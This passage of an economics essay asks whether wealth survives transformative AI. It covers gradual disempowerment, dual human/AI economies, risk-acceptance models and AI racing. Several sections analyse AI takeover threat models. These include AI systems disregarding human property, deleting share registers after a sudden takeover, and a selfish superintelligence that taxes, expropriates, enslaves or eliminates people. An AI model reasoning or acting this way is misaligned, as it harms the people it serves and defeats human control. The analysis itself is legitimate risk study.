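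Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, but regard such rules mostly as a stopgap. Companies would have a strong incentive to evade them, and countries that enforced them might fall behind those that did not. Britain's landowners faced a similar problem. They controlled Parliament and could have obstructed the new industries, but an individual landowner could make a lot of money by selling land to a railway or leasing it to a mine.

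The comparison also assumes that AI systems would serve themselves, as industrialists did. Landowners would have fared very differently if every engineer and factory manager had been bound to work for whichever landowner paid for their training. AI that reliably served its owner would remove much of the conflict between owners and managers, and its gains would go to the owner. Millidge sees little direct economic reason to build AI that pursues its own long-term goals. Such systems might instead come from mistakes, hostile developers or a gradual increase in autonomy, with each step making an AI product slightly more useful.

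Banning AI systems from owning property would help keep legal title in human hands, but it would not guarantee that humans keep control. An AI system that chooses a company's investments, suppliers and managers already has most of the power that ownership is supposed to give.

### How legal rights could lose their effect

Kulveit and colleagues explain how owners' rights might remain in law but stop working in practice. Like Borretti, they expect a state to need people less once AI can do the work of its soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue also depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that got most of its revenue from AI companies might behave the same way.

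Redistribution could make this worse. If people lived mainly on government payments, the state would gain power over them as their own influence on it declined. A tax on AI companies might protect people's incomes for years while making them more dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

The legal system could also become too complicated for people to use. Politicians might still pass laws, but rely on AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what existing law means. Courts might use AI to interpret those laws. Elections and trials would continue, but people would have much less effect on the outcome.

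Suppose the investor owns 5 per cent of a company run by AI, and the company sells its most valuable business to another firm. The investor still owns 5 per cent. No human can check the analysis needed to tell whether the price was fair, and a judge relies on AI to assess it. After several such sales, each lawful, the investor's stake might be worth very little.

The investor could also hire AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, and a reliable delegate could challenge an unfair sale. Companies run by AI would also need enforceable contracts with one another, which would give them some reason to preserve the courts. If the courts let companies cheat human shareholders, AI systems that owned shares might treat their own holdings as less secure.

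These protections could last a long time. But a delegate can only present the owner's case, and cannot restore the political power that once gave governments a reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each AI system followed its instructions, competition could still push companies and governments to neglect human interests.

Owners' income might also buy less of what they need. If human spending became a tiny part of the economy, companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that serve people. Entertainment could be almost free while food and housing became very expensive.

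### Two economies on one planet

Growiec and colleagues describe what might follow if AI systems kept the income from their own services. At first the AI systems respect people's ownership of physical capital, so both people and AI systems accumulate machines in what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy. As human work becomes negligible compared with AI, the human share of the economy falls towards zero, even if the human part does not shrink in absolute terms.

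How fast people's share of capital shrinks depends on whether they can invest in the AI part of the economy. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all capital and AI systems own 10 per cent. If people's capital grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' capital by 30 per cent, each side owns half after about 10 years. After about 32 years people own only 1 per cent, although they are nearly five times as rich as at the start. If people could instead earn the same 30 per cent as the AI systems and reinvest nine tenths of it, their share would still fall to half, but only after about 94 years. The AI systems would gain share even at equal returns because, with no living expenses and no heirs, they can reinvest everything, like the patient savers in the earlier argument about permanent fortunes.

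Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall. The investor's $800 million in AI companies is a claim on the income that the AI systems would begin to keep, while the homeowner has less of this income to lose. The investor could become poorer, which would narrow the gap between the two households without the homeowner gaining anything.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) gives another reason why the two economies might separate. In its model, if some AI agents are much more powerful than people and weaker AI agents, the weaker group does not use the stronger group's products in equilibrium, so it gains nothing from them. This result concerns trade in products, so people who owned shares in the stronger economy could still receive dividends, as long as someone enforced their claims.

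A dual economy might not last, because both parts need energy, land and minerals. Competition for land could hurt even a family that owns its home. Suppose the land under the house is worth $100,000 and taxed at 1 per cent a year. If demand from AI companies made the land 50 times as valuable, the tax would rise from $1,000 to $50,000. The family could sell the land for $5 million, but would then face the same inflated prices everywhere else. The renter would face those prices with no land to sell.

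Growiec and colleagues warn that a conflict over resources could lead AI systems to disregard human property rights and take all physical capital. People's incomes would then be whatever the AI systems chose to allow, possibly nothing. The conflict might never happen if the AI economy expanded into space. That would depend on whether building there was cheaper for AI systems than outbidding or displacing people on Earth.

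### What a sudden takeover would do to legal claims

After a sudden AI takeover, no human court could enforce an owner's claims. AI systems could, for example, delete the owner's name from a company's share register.

Claims sometimes survive the loss of the government that protected them. In 1918 the Soviet government refused to repay the tsar's foreign debts. Nearly eighty years later, Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small part of what the bondholders had lost, because it wanted to borrow from Western investors. In Borretti's scenario, where a human state seizes the property of the rich, a foreign government might likewise take the owners' side. After a worldwide AI takeover, no outside government could do so, and even if the AI systems spared people, they might have no reason to keep track of who had owned what.

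### The case that a selfish AI would tax people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a selfish AI might let people keep some of what they produce. He assumes an AI that wants resources, gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for people to punish. He adapts Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship, in which a secure dictator taxes people instead of robbing them because people who expect to lose everything stop producing.

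Suppose the AI wants zinc, which people mine. It can take everything in the first year and get S. People then have little reason to work, so it gets only s in each later year. Alternatively, it can take a moderate tax T every year and leave people enough to keep mining. Each year's income is worth δ times as much to the AI as the previous year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. The AI does better by taxing if:

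T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to:

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people when δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because software can run indefinitely and make backups of itself. Some safety researchers have proposed building AI that cares only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI would have more reason to take everything at once.

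People would do better if several equally strong AI systems competed for what people produce. People could leave the territory of an AI that took too much, so each AI would take less to keep them. This requires that people can move and that the AI systems don't collude.

Thompson also considers an AI that expects only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on, which would leave little worth stealing. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance, and it would do so if buying the later goods was worth more to it than ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. This strategy requires people to hold back production together, even though any one of them might hope to produce more without being noticed.

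### What the argument assumes about people's usefulness

Thompson's model assumes that T, the tax the AI collects each year, is always greater than s, the amount it could earn each year after taking people's property. The conclusion depends on this assumption. Suppose the AI could remove people from their land and run the mines itself, earning 60 a year instead of 10. Taking everything would then bring in more than the tax in the first year and every later year, so taxation would not be worthwhile however patient the AI was.

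Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might prefer to use its computing power on difficult engineering and leave mining to people. This gives people's work some value, but people also consume resources that the AI could use. If a person produces $10,000 worth of goods a year and uses land and energy that machines could turn into $15,000 worth, the AI gains by replacing the person. Full automation makes such cases more likely, because the AI can build more machines whenever it has too few.

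Thompson acknowledges that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People might then pay it to stop, and Thompson argues that the greater the harm, the more they would want to find a way to pay. But wanting to pay doesn't help if they own nothing the AI needs. The model also leaves out the danger that people pose to the AI. They might sabotage it or build a rival, and an AI that feared this could give up some tax revenue to get rid of them.

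The argument is strongest for an early takeover, when AI still depends on human workers and could not quickly replace them. It weakens as robots take on the remaining work, so a bargain that made sense for the AI in its first decade in power might end in its second.

Even where Thompson is right, the people worth protecting would be those who produce something. An AI might commit to a fixed tax rate or a fair legal process to encourage new investment. But the work and saving behind existing fortunes have already happened, so the AI could seize those fortunes once and lose little future output, provided people believed it would not do so again.

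The investor, who contributes only ownership, might therefore lose everything while the renter kept a job. But the renter might not be free. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people, which would have an interest in feeding, educating and healing them only as far as this increased what they produced.

### Bunkers and foreign homes

Wealthy people can buy shelters and homes abroad to protect themselves from disasters. These help against dangers that pass or that affect only some countries, but an AI takeover might be permanent and global. The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody points out that someone in a bunker is waiting for the world outside to become safe again, which may never happen if AI systems remain in control. Most shelters also depend on stored food, spare parts and people who can repair the equipment. Ten years' supplies would last the owner ten years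 at most, and the shelter could fail sooner if the staff left or the air filters broke.

The writer A. Nobody goes much further and claims that no one could survive if AI set out to kill everyone, but gives little evidence for this. A shelter might help if a takeover failed, or if the main danger was a temporary breakdown in food and electricity supplies. It would protect the investor's life for a while, but not the $1 billion, which is nearly all claims on companies and governments outside the shelter.

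A second home abroad offers more protection if people lose control gradually. Some countries might restrict AI ownership or guarantee their residents food and housing, and an owner with residence rights there could move. But Kulveit and colleagues' warning about competition applies to these countries too. If they grew more slowly than countries that put few limits on AI, they might eventually be unable to protect their own land and resources. The owner would have to move early, while foreign governments still wanted rich immigrants and needed what their money could buy.

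## How much a larger fortune would be worth to its owner

Even if a fortune survives and grows a hundredfold, its owner's life may improve very little, because each extra dollar does less for a person than the one before. An extra $1,000 could save the renter from eviction, while the investor would probably not notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where "utility" is a number that stands for how good a person's life is to them.

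Almost everyone agrees that extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, but economists disagree about how quickly its value falls. The rate matters because becoming much richer through AI might also mean accepting a chance of dying from it.

### One gamble under two assumptions

Suppose a gamble will either multiply a person's yearly spending by 100 for the rest of their life or kill them. Let death have a value of zero, and let spending of $1,000 a year be the floor at which life is worth no more than death. Two common formulas for the utility u of spending c dollars a year are:

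Logarithmic: u = ln(c/1,000)

Bounded: u = 1 − 1,000/c

Under the logarithmic formula, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of utility. Under the bounded formula, utility approaches 1 as spending rises but never reaches it. The formulas correspond to γ values of 1 and 2 in the earlier rule for interest rates.

If p is the chance of death, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p) × u(100c) is greater than u(c). The highest acceptable risk is therefore:

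p = 1 − u(c)/u(100c)

Suppose the investor spends $10 million a year and the renter spends $50,000. Under the logarithmic formula, winning would raise the investor's utility from 9.2 to 13.8, which justifies a risk of up to 33 per cent. It would raise the renter's utility from 3.9 to 8.5, which justifies a risk of up to 54 per cent. Under the bounded formula, winning would raise the investor's utility only from 0.9999 to 0.999999, so the investor should accept a risk of no more than about 0.01 per cent. The renter's limit under this formula is about 2 per cent.

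The investor's two limits differ by a factor of more than 3,000 because only the bounded formula sets a maximum on how good a life money can buy. The investor already has 99.99 per cent of that maximum, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk of death above one in 10,000. Under the logarithmic formula, which has no maximum, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death.

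The $1,000 floor is arbitrary, but what people pay for safety provides a check on it. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life to an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that such a person consumes. The last two rows of this table use floors that make each formula agree with that ratio:

| Formula and floor | Investor's highest acceptable risk | Renter's highest acceptable risk |
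|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $1,000 | 33% | 54% |
| Bounded, $1,000 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Logarithmic, about $100 | 29% | 43% |
| Bounded, about $5,700 | 0.06% | 11% |

The investor's limit is still about 500 times as high under one formula as under the other. People's spending on safety cannot show which formula is right, because it reflects how they value their lives at their present income, not at a hundred times that income.

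### Growth against extinction in Jones's models

Jones's main subject is when a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simpler of two models, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as society uses the AI, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. It is about 6 for the average American today and rises as people get richer. If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10:

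| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, the threshold falls to 5. Since v is already 6, society should not use the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the useful finding is how much the answer depends on them.

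Jones also points out that poor people should accept more risk than rich people. With γ at 2, growth of 10 per cent would justify a yearly risk of up to 1.3 per cent for the renter but only 0.006 per cent for the investor. With γ at 1, which gives the logarithmic formula, the limits are 1.6 and 0.9 per cent, so the investor should still refuse a 1 per cent risk.

In the second model, society takes the whole risk at once. If it survives, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest chances of extinction worth accepting:

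| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10 per cent growth does. Doubling life expectancy justifies far more, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. For people who already live well, better medicine would be a much stronger reason than money to accept the risks of AI.

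These limits may be too high. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases the paper considers, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no weight.

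### What a much longer life would justify

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If AI cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence at once would then lengthen the average life if:

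(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends on people valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 today and 1,400 about 33, so the limit drops to 44 per cent.

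People could also wait for AI to become safer, although some of them would die in the meantime. Assuming that research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays as best:

| What the calculation counts | If the risk today is 20% | If the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
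| The same, if life after AI is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, if each extra year is also worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last row assumes that extra years lose value much more slowly than extra money does in Jones's cautious cases, which is one reason the delays stay short. Bostrom warns that the models do not support any policy on their own, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

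The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom most people also care about. He expects few people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe to live to 1,000, and argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. The 1 per cent figure is a guess, but his objection is a strong one against using the model to decide for everyone, though weaker against using it to estimate what one person stands to gain. Using an earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole.

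Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure. An elderly billionaire belongs to both groups. With the 3 per cent discount, and if the alternative is never building superintelligence, someone with 12 years left to live should accept a risk of up to 73 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for someone with 50 years left.

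### What could keep extra money valuable

In Bostrom's model everyone gets the same long life, so a larger fortune makes no difference. It would matter if life-extending treatments were expensive. An 80-year-old might die before the price fell, so for a few years a fortune could buy centuries of life. Staying alive for thousands of years might also remain expensive. A commenter on Laine's essay about capital suggests that twice the resources might support a life twice as long. Extra money would then keep nearly all its value for anyone who values each year equally.

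Other inventions could have a similar effect. People usually give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, but Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that new goods can reverse this. For example, if inventions raised the ceiling in the bounded formula from 1 to 1.2, the investor should accept a risk of about 17 per cent to reach it, instead of 0.01 per cent. The investor would then have a reason to want the inventions, but this would be a reason to want a larger fortune only if the inventions stayed expensive.

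Status goods are things people want partly because few others can have them, such as the best house on a famous beach. Their prices tend to rise with total wealth, so a larger fortune helps its owner buy them only if it moves the owner up the wealth ranking. The investor already outranks almost everyone and has little room to rise. But people often compare themselves with a few rivals, and the world's 3,000th-richest person may care a great deal about the 2,999 people who are richer.

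Money might also buy improvements to a person's mind. Another commenter on Laine's essay argues that people today can use intelligence to make money but cannot use money to become more intelligent, and that AI could reverse both. People who paid for improvements early could use their new abilities to get further improvements, until others had no chance of catching up.

If that is right, having money at the start would be extremely valuable. But nobody knows what such improvements would cost. If they worked like software, copies might soon be almost free. If they needed a lot of computing power, the richest people could stay ahead. The investor could also hire AI systems to do the thinking, which might provide most of the practical benefits without altering the investor's own mind.

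Some aims can absorb any amount of money. A person who wants to found settlements around distant stars and influence how people live there can do about twice as much with twice the resources. If utility rises in proportion to resources, a hundredfold gain justifies a 99 per cent risk of losing everything.

This changes if losing means everyone dies, because extinction would also prevent the settlements that other people might have founded. In Jones's case of infinite consumption without longer life, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. So although a fortune is more useful to a person with very large aims, that person also has more reason to avoid a catastrophe.

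Most people probably have mixed aims. If the investor's utility is 99 parts the bounded formula and one part the logarithmic one, the acceptable risk in the original gamble rises from 0.01 to about 4 per cent. Even a minor aim that money never fully satisfies can therefore make a much larger fortune worth some risk.

### Whether the losers would be rich too

Scott Alexander's January 2026 reply to Silicon Valley's fear of a "permanent underclass" relies on diminishing returns. He imagines a future in which a few AI owners have whole galaxies. Dario Amodei has pledged to give 10 per cent of his wealth to less fortunate people, so Alexander says the worst outcome for his own well-off readers would be owning "a terraformed moon" in one of Amodei's galaxies.

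In *Open Thread 415* (2026), Alexander doubts that having tens of millions of dollars before AI arrives, instead of hundreds of thousands, would bring much more than pride. Alexander argues that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares today becomes $2.5 million, and people with no savings could live as well as they do now if charity and government together redistributed 1 per cent of all wealth. After a millionfold increase, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. In the United States today, about 2 per cent of income goes to charity and the government redistributes about 25 per cent.

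The arithmetic works for things that machines can make in large quantities, but not for land if its price keeps pace with total wealth. It also depends on someone continuing to redistribute wealth. One commenter on Laine's essay doubts that rich people's generosity towards distant strangers would survive the cultural changes that superintelligence might bring. Alexander takes the danger of coups and gradual disempowerment seriously, but replies that becoming somewhat richer would not protect anyone from them.

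Alexander also accepts that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the economy grows enough to help them, and recommends having savings for that period. The bounded formula, with its $1,000 floor, supports this priority. If the renter's spending fell from $50,000 to $21,000, they would lose about 280 times as much utility as the investor could gain from unlimited wealth.

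### Spending now or saving for later

Some people who say that money won't matter after AI arrives mean only that saving for that time is a bad plan. A commenter on Laine's essay argues that savings may not survive the transition, and that if they do, small sums may satisfy most personal wants. A nice house greatly improves life today, but owning a whole planet may be little better than owning half of one.

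The commenter argues that people who want influence should also spend early. They can try now to persuade AI companies to build particular values into their systems, competing against perhaps only billions of dollars. After AI arrives, they would be competing against everyone else's savings, which might total $100 trillion.

Another commenter tried to compare giving $1 million to AI safety now with saving it. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. Few people have impartial long-term aims, so a saver who does might get a larger share of the influence over such matters, perhaps one part in 100 million. If an extra $10 billion for AI safety lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, $1 million given now would lower it by one part in a million and do about 100 times as much good as saving. This result depends almost entirely on the guess of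 one percentage point. If the $10 billion lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a point, giving and saving would do about equally well.

Laine replied that the case against saving is probably correct, though not obvious, and that the essay was not meant as advice to save. Laine thinks people can shape the world unusually well through hard work now, and worries that many will seek security in highly paid finance or AI jobs while telling themselves that AI is the reason. But Laine regards money as a flexible resource at a time when the value of work may collapse. For people who aren't trying to influence AI, Laine would put social connections ahead of money, because connections would help even if politics decided who got what.

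How much utility the investor would lose by giving money away now depends, as with the gamble, on the choice of utility formula. Suppose the investor gave away $900 million and cut yearly spending from $10 million to $1 million. With the $1,000 floor, they would lose less than 0.1 per cent of their utility under the bounded formula, but a quarter under the logarithmic one.

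## Strategic reasons for the wealthy to back frontier AI

A person who thinks AI might kill everyone can still have a selfish reason to invest in it. The usual argument has four premises:

- Others will build transformative AI anyway.
- One backer who holds back barely changes the risk.
- If people keep control of AI, a stake in it will pay very well.
- If they lose control, no other holding would have helped.

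If all four hold, backing AI is at least as good as staying out in every case:

| | People keep control of AI | People lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Back frontier AI | Ordinary fortune plus a large gain | Loses everything |
| Stay out | Ordinary fortune | Loses everything |

Backing frontier AI is the better choice if people keep control of it, and the choice makes no difference if they don't. So even someone who sees a 90 per cent chance of losing control should invest, provided that investing does not raise that chance.

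### Whether others would build it anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But even if someone is certain to build it eventually, backers can affect when and how carefully they do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Competitive pressure also makes developers less able to stop when their tests show danger, which makes the tests much less useful.

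Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. *What if we just didn't build AGI* describes a coordination problem in which everyone may privately think the race is madness but nobody wants to be the one urging caution. If so, the first premise is partly self-fulfilling, since each backer keeps going because the others do.

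### What one company's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster capability research shortens this period and leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

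A company that delays by a month receives its profits later and is more likely to lose the market to a rival. It also counts only a third of the danger it prevents, because the other two companies bear the rest. It will therefore accept the delay only if this reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the three companies would require if they decided together.

If all three race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. A common limit on capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If one company keeps to the limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance falls to 57 per cent. This 18-point reduction is about a quarter of what the common limit achieves, but it is still large for anyone whose life is at stake.

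In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four, so someone who funds a new competitor may add more danger than someone who invests in an existing company. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, and the results depend on them. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a common limit would remove 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

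If these numbers are right, the second premise is false for a leading company. It is more plausible for a person who supplies a little of the company's money, because other investors could replace most of that person's money. Someone who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company no money, while a founder or an early backer may be very hard to replace.

### Restraint that depends on what others do

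A company can also offer to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when profit-seeking firms would keep to such a bargain. Two firms can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a speed v, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at a rate summarised by h. Profits grow at a rate a with a firm's own capability and shrink at a rate b with its rival's. The outcome depends on h:

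| Size of the hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − v)(a − b) | Only racing |
| h between the two limits | Racing or restraint |
| h above (1 − v)a | Restraint, but not racing in all circumstances |

Suppose v is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5, and a hazard below 0.5 isn't enough to stop them. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up growth of 1. If the hazard is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile for the leader, at least briefly, even against a rival that always races.

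Between the limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The firms can sustain restraint if each keeps to the safe pace while the other does, and threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. The threat works only if they can see each other's progress. A firm that can hide new models for a long time builds a large lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

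The wealthy could therefore help by funding ways to monitor a joint slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support work on tools for a joint slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and verify that members comply. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

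In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) recommends pausing first and then negotiating with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to press ahead, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. The payoff table leaves out such options because it assumes that a person who doesn't back AI does nothing about the risk.

### Whether only an AI stake would help

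The third premise needs qualifying. A small group that controls AI might not honour outsiders' shares, and competition might eventually drive the profits of AI software towards zero. Other assets would also gain from a boom, so the reward for backing AI is only what the stake earns beyond the return on an index fund or land.

The fourth premise fits a sudden takeover but not a gradual loss of control, during which land and shares could keep producing income for decades. And people who expect a sudden takeover can spend their money before it happens.

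### The break-even condition

Once backing AI can raise the risk, the choice depends on how much it raises it. Let V be how good the backer's life would be with an ordinary fortune if people keep control of AI, and let G be the improvement from a successful stake. Disaster has a value of zero. The chance that people keep control is p if the backer stays out and p − ε if the backer invests. Staying out is worth pV and backing is worth (p − ε)(V + G), so backing is better if:

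pG > ε(V + G)

The left side is the gain multiplied by its probability. The right side is the added chance of disaster multiplied by everything the backer would lose, including the gain. The original argument is the case where ε is zero.

Suppose p is 90 per cent and the homeowner puts $10,000 into an AI company's public offering. If people keep control, the shares earn $20,000 more than an index fund would, so the expected gain is $18,000. Charles Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death implies a value of about $10 million for the homeowner's life. The purchase is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 0.18 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

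It almost certainly adds far less. If an offering the size of Anthropic's, about $94 billion, added one percentage point and every dollar contributed equally, the homeowner's $10,000 would add about one chance in a billion, which would cost the homeowner about one cent.

A founder has much more influence. Suppose success would raise the founder's spending from $10 million to $1 billion a year, and the company adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The largest increase the founder should accept depends on the attitude to risk described in the previous section. This limit is 30 points under the logarithmic formula, which makes founding the company easily worthwhile, but 0.009 points under the bounded formula, less than a hundredth of the risk the company adds. On Gan's figures, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 43 per cent even with restraint, which lowers the logarithmic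 limit to 14 points. Racing adds 18 points, so the founder should hold back under either formula.

If $94 billion adds one point of risk, the investor's $800 million adds 0.0085 points, just under the bounded limit of 0.009. If other investors would have supplied nine tenths of the money anyway, the investor is responsible for only a tenth of that risk.

But donating the money to safety work could be even better. If $10 billion would remove one point of risk, as guessed earlier, $800 million would remove 0.08 points. Under the bounded formula, the investor would be better off donating, even after cutting spending from $10 million to $2 million a year. Under the logarithmic formula, backing AI for a hundredfold gain remains far better. Both figures for how money affects the risk are guesses, so the comparison mainly shows that a selfish person could rationally choose either option.

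### Maresca's contest for future AI labour

If backers are competing for shares of a fixed prize, each can gain only at the others' expense. Maresca models such a contest in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, all households start with equal wealth, and transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. Maresca takes these probabilities from two forecasts, one by researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

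When AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year and AI does all the work. The total amount of labour stays the same, but the wages now go to whoever controls the AI. Each household receives an allotment of AI labour that depends on its capital k at that moment, compared with the average K:

allotment = (k/K)^λ / (average of (k/K)^λ over all households)

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much capital as another gets twice as much, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. Maresca thinks λ could well be above 1, because the richest may have an advantage in gaining control of AI.

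Saving then also increases the allotment a household would receive if AI arrives. Suppose λ is 1, a household has $100,000 of capital, and its allotment would be worth $1 million in future wages. Another $1,000 of capital would raise the allotment by 1 per cent, or $10,000. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving next year, the expected gain is about $100, which adds 10 percentage points to the return on the extra saving.

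Every household makes the same calculation and saves more, so nobody gets ahead. Interest rates rise because only capital counts towards the allotment. A household that lends its money gives up a chance to win AI labour, and borrowers have to compensate it:

| One-year interest rate in the first year | No contest (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 3.05% | 9.85% | 10.87% |
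| Metaculus forecast | 3.07% | 16.34% | 18.51% |

The contest is very wasteful in this model. Households at first save about 80 per cent of what the economy produces. Without the contest, they would consume more than they produced for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. Competition therefore cuts their initial consumption by at least four fifths and leaves everyone's share of AI labour unchanged. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by competing but all would be better off if they agreed not to.

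Maresca concedes that the saving rates are extreme, and two of the model's assumptions exaggerate the waste. The model fixes the amount of AI labour, whereas real savings can pay for more data centres and so more AI. It also assumes that saving doesn't affect when AI arrives, though more investment would probably bring it sooner. Earlier arrival would be a benefit if AI were safe. But the model leaves out the possibility of disaster, and if haste makes AI more dangerous, as in Gan's model, the competition could be harmful as well as wasteful.

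Real households are also far from equal. The renter cannot save at a rate of 80 per cent. If λ is 2, the investor, who is 2,000 times as rich as the homeowner, would receive four million times as much AI labour. Today's real interest rates of about 3 per cent suggest that few people have begun to compete in this way.

### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which competitors sacrifice safety, rather than consumption as in Maresca's contest. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures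 enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is xse/μ. The cost is x/n, because the lower safety matters only if the team wins, which has a chance of 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

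s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s, while a larger μ raises it, because cutting corners helps less when skill decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
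|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

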